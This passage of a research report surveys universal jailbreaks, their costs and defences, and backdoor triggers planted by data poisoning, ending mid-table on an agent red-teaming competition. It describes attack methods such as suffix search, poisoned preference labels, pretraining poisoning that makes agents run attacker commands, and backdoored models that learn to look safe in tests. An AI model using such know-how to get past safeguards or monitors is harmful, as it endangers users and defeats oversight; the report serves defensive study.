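The researchers also tested the opposite change on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention output at the last markers from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed one part of the computation in both directions and observed the results.

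The agreeing opening accounts for only part of the suffix's effect. In another test, the researchers wrote that opening into the answer themselves, so the suffix didn't have to produce it. Blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

To measure how strongly a suffix influences the last marker, they used a dominance score:

$$D = \frac{\langle y_{\text{suffix}},\; y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

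The vector *y* is everything that attention adds to the last marker at one layer of the model, and *y_suffix* is the part that comes from the suffix. The brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how much the two vectors point the same way. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so *D* is roughly the suffix's share of the influence. The suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, while the harmful request contributed very little.

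This could explain universality. If little information about the request reaches the place where the answer begins, its subject should make little difference. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more universal suffixes scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at one of the model's middle-to-late layers. They call that correlation moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

The researchers also based a defence on this finding. While the model runs, software ranks the contributions from the user's text to the last markers by attention score, and reduces each of the top 1% to a tenth of its strength. The researchers tested this on 1,500 jailbreak prompts that had worked on the unprotected models about 60% of the time.

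| Model | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, and scores on two tests of general ability dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points. The defence needs no further training, but it does need access to the model's internal computation, so a business that rents a closed model can't add it. The test prompts used suffixes made for undefended models, so an attacker who knew about the defence might find suffixes that avoid it. The defence may also do less against hand-written prompts like Skeleton Key, since the one hand-written jailbreak in the comparison was much less dominant.

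### Why the same text often fails on another model

Ben-Tov and colleagues made suffixes separately for each model, so their work better explains why one suffix works for many requests than why it would work on a model that wasn't used to make it. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) calls this transfer between models an open problem. It hypothesizes that a trigger may look like gibberish to people but be close, in the model's numerical representation, to the harmful text the attacker wants, so the model would be continuing something meaningful.

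Consistent with this idea, Zou and colleagues found that some of their strings contained readable fragments that were roughly requests for the opening they wanted. Another model could presumably read those fragments too. Many of their other strings had no such clear structure.

They also thought the rates on OpenAI's models were high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its imitation. The effect of adding Guanaco supports the view that the choice of source models matters. Suffixes made with Vicuna alone worked on at most 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, while the suffix made with both Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 37.6%. On GPT-4, however, the rate fell from 34.5% to 29.1% when Guanaco was added.

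The most direct challenge came a year later, when *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) reported that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. The main difference was how developers had trained the models to behave. Some had used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, while others had used preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The models trained on preferences were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers made specifically to attack them.

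The 2023 search succeeded easily on Vicuna and Guanaco, but both were fine-tuned on examples, so its success may be weak evidence about models with stronger training. Stronger training would also help to explain why Claude 2 complied with only about seven of 388 requests under the best single suffix. Zou and colleagues thought that a filter in Claude's chat interface might also have contributed.

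But the training method can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's preferences, and the single suffix still worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat the same way, yet a suffix that Zou and colleagues made directly against its 7-billion-parameter version worked on 84 of 100 new requests. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models resist even direct attacks. The requests, the settings and the standard for success may all have differed, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

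The evidence best supports the claim that a suffix can work on many requests to the model it targets and sometimes on other models, especially similar ones. It doesn't support the idea that one string works on every model. If an operator tries a published suffix on its own assistant and it fails, the operator still knows little about what a new search against the same model would find.

Resistance to suffixes also doesn't reliably predict resistance to hand-written prompts. The suffixes of 2023 almost never worked on Claude 2, but a year later Microsoft reported that Claude 2's successor, Claude 3 Opus, complied fully with Skeleton Key. Prompts in ordinary language may well work on more models than suffixes do, because they rely on a model's ability to follow instructions and not on quirks of its parameters. But the evidence for this is weaker, because Microsoft and HiddenLayer made the broadest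 claims about single prompts and neither supported them with success rates as detailed as those for the suffixes.

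## Do universal jailbreaks still work on the strongest models of 2026?

Universal jailbreaks still work on the strongest models, at least for expert testers with good access. In mid-2026, such testers were still finding them for OpenAI's leading models, often within hours. This has become much harder, however, and the best-defended models now withstand combinations of publicly known tricks that still work on some competing models. Nearly all of this testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks, so it is of limited use to someone whose agent pays bills.

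### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies measures a model's resistance by how long his team at AISI takes to break it, which he calls a rough metric.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two models, six months apart) | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
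| Subject of the requests (same model) | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer (latest models) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The ten-minute attack on the older model used a method that was already public, so part of the improvement may be that a known attack stopped working. That would be useful, but it wouldn't make every new attack 40 times harder to find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives a 40-fold difference, but only for certain categories of malicious request. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

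Davies compared models' results in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. Some researchers had expected models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming smarter, but Davies credits most of the improvement to deliberate spending on extra training and classifiers. That would explain why the same model can take five hours to jailbreak on biology and ten minutes on other subjects.

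AISI's experts later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both that article and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including in multi-turn agent settings. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

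Universal jailbreaks also worked on the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

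AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal without this access would probably need longer, but there are many more outsiders than testers, and they can keep trying for months after release.

### Why one reusable attack matters so much in cyber

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* turns without a block is

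$$P(\text{no block}) = p^n$$

An attacker with an independent 90% chance of success at each of 50 turns has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at all of them. The attacker can retry, but retries take time and may get the account banned. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty because the attacker can find it once and keep using it.

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. If a request is disguised so elaborately that the model loses track of what it was asked to do, the attacker gains little by getting past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore tested its own attacks using CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted a success only when the model solved the task and the attack got past every safeguard.

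OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after the company added further mitigations.

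That zero applies to only one attack. AISI's testers kept finding others that worked on the same family of models, so even a very large automated search doesn't find them all. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

### Newer models, different measurements

OpenAI claims a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also cites internal and external testing for its broader claim that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks."

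A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, whereas AISI's experts keep changing their attack until something works. A model that refuses 91.5% of a company's test set could therefore still be broken by a new jailbreak within hours, or it could hold out for weeks.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, has results for models released as late as November 2026. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards.

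| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for one attempt, but attackers rarely stop at one. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give an attacker about a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. A request that fails once may keep failing, which would lower that chance, while an attacker who learns from each failure may raise it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the chemical and biological safeguards in Gray Swan's tests weakened under sustained pressure. A single success is also much less than a universal jailbreak.

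### What a jailbreak costs to find

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the difficulty of universal jailbreaking in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, encodings and fabricated earlier turns. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

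| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. The experts hadn't tailored their combinations to any one model, so the researchers think tailored attacks would succeed even more often.

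The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that passes the threshold in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the attack as working in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support that. None of the expert combinations passed the threshold in biology. For cyber alone, the cost was $24. It can be lower than the overall figure because the overall calculation counts a jailbreak that works in several domains only once.

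The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker might find a universal jailbreak after several hundred more tries, or might never find one. The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, so they are measures of difficulty rather than market prices.

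FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found them in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6. Timm and colleagues also found none for GPT-5.5, which AISI broke in six hours. Changes to OpenAI's safeguards between the tests may explain some of this, but a difference in method probably matters more. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, while AISI's experts could adjust theirs after each block. FAR.AI's test can show that a model is easy to break, as it did for Grok and Gemini, but passing it shows only that common attacks in fixed form don't work.

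A later release isn't always safer. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. This is consistent with Davies's view that resistance comes from specific investment.

### What raised the cost

The best-documented investment is the safety classifier. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained the first Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The classifiers check both prompts and answers. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Anthropic reported that they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts.

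A large classifier that reads everything is expensive, and it blocks some harmless requests too. Anthropic changed the design in 2026 to reduce both problems. As Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains, a cheap probe first looks at the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. If the probe adds a cost *a* to every exchange, the stronger classifier adds *b*, and the probe passes on a share *f* of the traffic, the average extra cost is

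$$a + f \times b$$

Suppose the probe adds 0.2% to the compute needed to run the model, the classifier adds 20% when it runs, and the probe sends 4% of exchanges to the classifier. Together they add 1%, compared with 20% for running the classifier on every exchange. These inputs are invented, but Anthropic reports a total of about 1% for its system and a much lower refusal rate than before. The company had found no universal jailbreak against the system when it published the results.

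OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model determines whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. For Sol and the mid-sized Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a likely problem, the software stops sending the answer to the user until another check finishes.

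On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. A long attack gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If the monitor's errors were independent, it would miss five dangerous cyber messages in a row about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak makes the errors depend on one another, because wording that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

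Developers can catch more attacks by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the harmless requests that the company knowingly blocks a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a slightly successful jailbreak may unlock nothing worse than an ordinary debugging task, but programmers also get refusals for legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than it gave any earlier model. It later narrowed the equivalent margin in biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the classifier now blocks many fewer benign requests than at launch.

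### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

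Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It reported that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had only unlocked work within the safety margin, where the blocked work is mostly routine defence.

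The company trained a new classifier anyway. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

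Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have obtained with the same technique, since an attacker might aim it at a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the company was assessing its own product while that product was off the market. The lifting of the controls doesn't settle the dispute either, because Anthropic had fixed the reported problem by then, and an official could have approved the repaired model while still considering the original jailbreak serious.

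SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a second dispute from the same month, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after launch and Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says such disagreements are common. He and his co-authors write that the companies listen to reports but contest the severity of the findings, decide on their own when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

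### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Software security has a common scale for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI had no equivalent, so after the suspension Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released its own framework in November 2026. Kumari lists four factors that closely match Anthropic's.

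| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's axis | The Forum's factor |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How much effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can others find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

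Under Anthropic's scheme, assessors score each axis and add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

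Universality is thus only one part of severity. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still matter if it reveals something dangerous. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, however, is rated CJS-0 no matter how broad, easy and well known the technique is.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from December 2021, to show that the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been high. A jailbroken model that finds it today gives an attacker no added capability, because scanners already detect it.

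This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It also supports the conclusion Anthropic had already reached about the Amazon report, since the company's main argument was that weaker models could do the same. People who accept that argument will give the report a low score, while those who doubt it will dispute the capability score instead of the overall verdict. The scale can narrow the disagreement to a question that testers can investigate, but someone, preferably not the developer, still has to do the testing.

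Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the Forum's version to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. That version is provisional. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Why a good score doesn't protect a bank account

Anthropic says its cyber classifiers should block ransomware, data theft, attacks on power or water systems and, for now, security testing of payment networks. Their scope excludes "general financial or crypto crimes and wallet stealing", as well as fraud and scams that don't involve malware or some other cyber element. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics and that it doesn't regard others as harmful.

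So the classifiers should react if someone asks Fable 5 to break into a bank's payment system, but nothing in particular should trigger them when a household assistant that already holds the owner's credential writes an ordinary-looking payment request.

OpenAI's priorities leave the same gap. One of the three cyber scenarios it guards against most closely is a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. Such an intrusion takes many steps, and the safeguards could stop it at any of them. Draining the household's $8,000 may take a single tool call, so the safeguards may have only one chance to stop it (*n* = 1 in the formula for getting through without a block).

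The severity scales are also poorly suited to household agents. They measure capability gain mostly as technical expertise, but a thief whose email triggers a payment gains the use of the owner's authority without gaining any expertise. Read literally, Anthropic's scale could rate a text that empties thousands of bank accounts as CJS-0. The scale was built for cyber jailbreaks, so this isn't an error, but it makes the scale a poor guide for agents. Kumari reports a more suitable test from Microsoft, which judges an incident by its consequences, including whether it set off automated actions.

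FAR.AI's 75% threshold also reflects what a would-be weapon maker needs. The hypothetical email that worked on 1% of households would fall far short of that threshold, even though it took $800,000. Davies's times for a single model suggest that resistance in one domain carries over poorly to others, even when the requests in each are plainly harmful. An improper payment is even less like the requests these safeguards target, so an operator has to test separately whether its agent will refuse one.

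## Can a secret trigger phrase be trained into a model?

Researchers have planted secret phrases, called backdoor triggers, in many models that they trained themselves. Someone with influence over the training data chooses a phrase and adds examples that pair it with the behaviour they want, a technique called data poisoning. Unlike a discovered suffix, the trigger is put there deliberately. The model behaves normally without it, so testers who don't happen to include it will miss the backdoor.

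### A word that switches off refusals

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a dishonest worker could plant a word that switches off a model's refusals in general. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

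The attacker is one of the people comparing answers. They write harmful requests, end each with the secret word, and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. If *r(p, x)* is the reward for answer *x* to request *p*, and *t* is the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(p,\, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p,\, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad\text{but}\quad r(p+t,\, x_{\text{harmful}}) > r(p+t,\, x_{\text{safe}})$$

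The researchers simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset and training the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

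Altering just 212 comparisons (0.5% of the data) was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers more often than not when the word was present. The chat model took far more, about 5% of the data or more than 2,000 comparisons, before the word reliably brought out harmful answers, including on topics where the attacker had never used it. The word had no effect on an unpoisoned model.

With a second round of training, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack on a single topic also worked at 3%, but carried over poorly to other topics.

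Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same requests in both stages of training. But they had to work with existing conversations, and an attacker who could write requests for a particular model might do better.

### What 250 documents can do

Most text used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, comes from the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

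Planting the trigger took no more than 250 documents at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. If that were true, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest, which trained on nearly 22 times as much text.

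The planted trigger made the models produce gibberish. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on certain web pages, but not to make it follow orders. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic calls the behaviour "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for getting past safeguards, which earlier research had found harder.

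In a separate experiment in the same paper, at a later stage of training, a trigger did make models comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would have to get the poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder than publishing a web page. The researchers suggest an attacker might do this by infiltrating a contractor that supplies the data.

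### Does safety training remove the trigger?

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a secret trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training designed to eliminate it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

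In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object that Hubinger's team planted the triggers after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and that a real attacker may not have such access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary safety training. The triggers that made models produce gibberish or leak their prompts still worked afterward. The trigger meant to switch off refusals did not measurably raise the share of unsafe answers.

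That last result may not hold for stronger models. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making them write nonsense, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models weren't capable enough to learn the more complicated response.

More recent results also disagree. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning produced a trigger that worked on over 90% of prompts, but later preference training on clean data deactivated it. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that earlier backdoors of this kind all failed against either renewed safety training or advanced defences, and claims that a new design lasts longer. Safety training can therefore remove some triggers, but a developer who doesn't know what the trigger is can't easily tell whether the training removed it.

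### A trigger that makes an agent act

The experiment closest to a password for payments involves an agent that types commands into a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, the same command can do many kinds of damage.

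One of the two kinds of trigger tested was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path containing a particular company's name, which may appear in the victim's own requests without any action by the attacker.

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
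| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are the shares of prompts on which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt is lower. For the 92.7% figure, it could be as low as about 8%, because 32 independent attempts with an 8% chance each give roughly a 93% chance of at least one success. However, an attacker whose trigger comes up often may need only one success. Without a trigger, the models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples on the same kinds of task. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

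The rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single 4-billion-parameter model trained with only 2,500 poisoned documents. The success rate rose with model size in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But they haven't tested any, and the models they trained are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

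Guessing a trigger is hopeless without some way to narrow the search. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible values. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which teams had to find the triggers in five Llama 2 models, each with a different trigger. The organisers poisoned 25% of the safety data to make the triggers strong, and gave the teams hints about the triggers' form.

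Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One contestant found one trigger exactly and another except for its final character. The top two teams compared how the five models represented each token, since poisoning should change the representations of trigger tokens more than those of other tokens. For four of the models, the winning team cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates, which leaves at most about 900 million five-token combinations, few enough for a guided search. But as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, a defender rarely has several copies of a model that differ mainly in how they were poisoned.

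The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs only the suspect model. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the trigger, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for pieces of text that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results and also describes probes that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a third method, which examines the model's parameters without running it.

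| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models (2024 contest) | Parameters of several closely related models | 1 of 5 triggers found exactly, 1 nearly |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files, and the ability to run them | 36 of 41 poisoned models detected, no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
| Reading the parameters | Model files only | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, 0 of 16 when the attacker adapted |
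| Probes | Internal activity while the model runs | Over 99% on a scale where chance is 50% |

All 36 of the scanner's detections were backdoors that produce a fixed output. It had more trouble with a trigger for writing insecure code, whose output varies. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned and the scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of clean models, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

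Triggers can be easier to find than an exact password. Microsoft found that fragments and misspellings of the trigger often work too, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can activate the same backdoor. However, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly kept refusing when given a similar but incorrect trigger, and an attacker can train for that precision.

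A trigger can also be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, according to work cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger.

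Probes avoid this problem because they look for the misbehaviour instead of the phrase. But their scores come from models with deliberately planted backdoors, and a signal that reveals a trigger may not help disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control what the model did next.

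### Is there a password for payments?

Researchers or contest organisers planted all the triggers in these experiments, in models under their own control. None of the studies reports a secret phrase that makes a deployed assistant pay someone. The studies didn't search deployed assistants for one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists.

To steal money, a thief would need a trigger that makes the household assistant write a particular payment request. Switching off refusals would not be enough, since the assistant doesn't refuse to pay bills. Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned web text can plant a fixed command, but that command has the same form on many computers. Payment tools have different names and formats, and an attacker who poisons web text years in advance won't know which one the assistant will use. It would be much easier for someone who fine-tunes a model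 for a known payment product, or who offers a tampered copy of an open model to the company building it. The fear is therefore reasonable for a model of uncertain origin and more speculative for a leading commercial model.

The most useful supply-chain checks depend on where the model comes from:

- A business that downloads an open model should get it from the original developer, verify that the files haven't changed, and scan them for both malware and triggers. Malware scanning finds hostile code in the files but not a behaviour stored in the parameters.
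- A business that rents a closed model can't run these scans, so it has to ask the developer how it screens training data and who can alter the model. It can still check any data it supplies for fine-tuning.
- A developer can record where its data came from and give less weight to anonymous web pages. It can also have one person write each request and another judge the answers, which Rando and Tramèr mention as a way to make feedback harder to poison.

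Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also plant harmless triggers in their own large training runs to learn which ones survive and whether their scanners find them. Filtering the data can't catch everything, because Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned text looked like ordinary prose. For an agent that can spend money, they favour checks on the action itself, such as limited permissions and human confirmation.

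## Do reusable attacks work on agents with tools, and do training and filters stop them?

Reusable attacks work on agents with tools. In two large public competitions, participants got every model they attacked to break its rules in simulated shops, inboxes and code repositories, sometimes by reusing nearly the same text in many situations. Developers have since trained some models to resist such attacks much better. Filters also help, but mostly against attackers who don't adjust to them.

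### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025

Tests of universal jailbreaks mostly measure whether a model will give out dangerous information. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants instead tried to make agents break the rules of a job. Gray Swan ran the challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

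The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a forbidden goal, and criteria for deciding whether the participant had reached it. In one, the participant had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though the agent had information that its user was 14. Participants could use direct attacks or indirect ones, such as instructions planted in a log entry.

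| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
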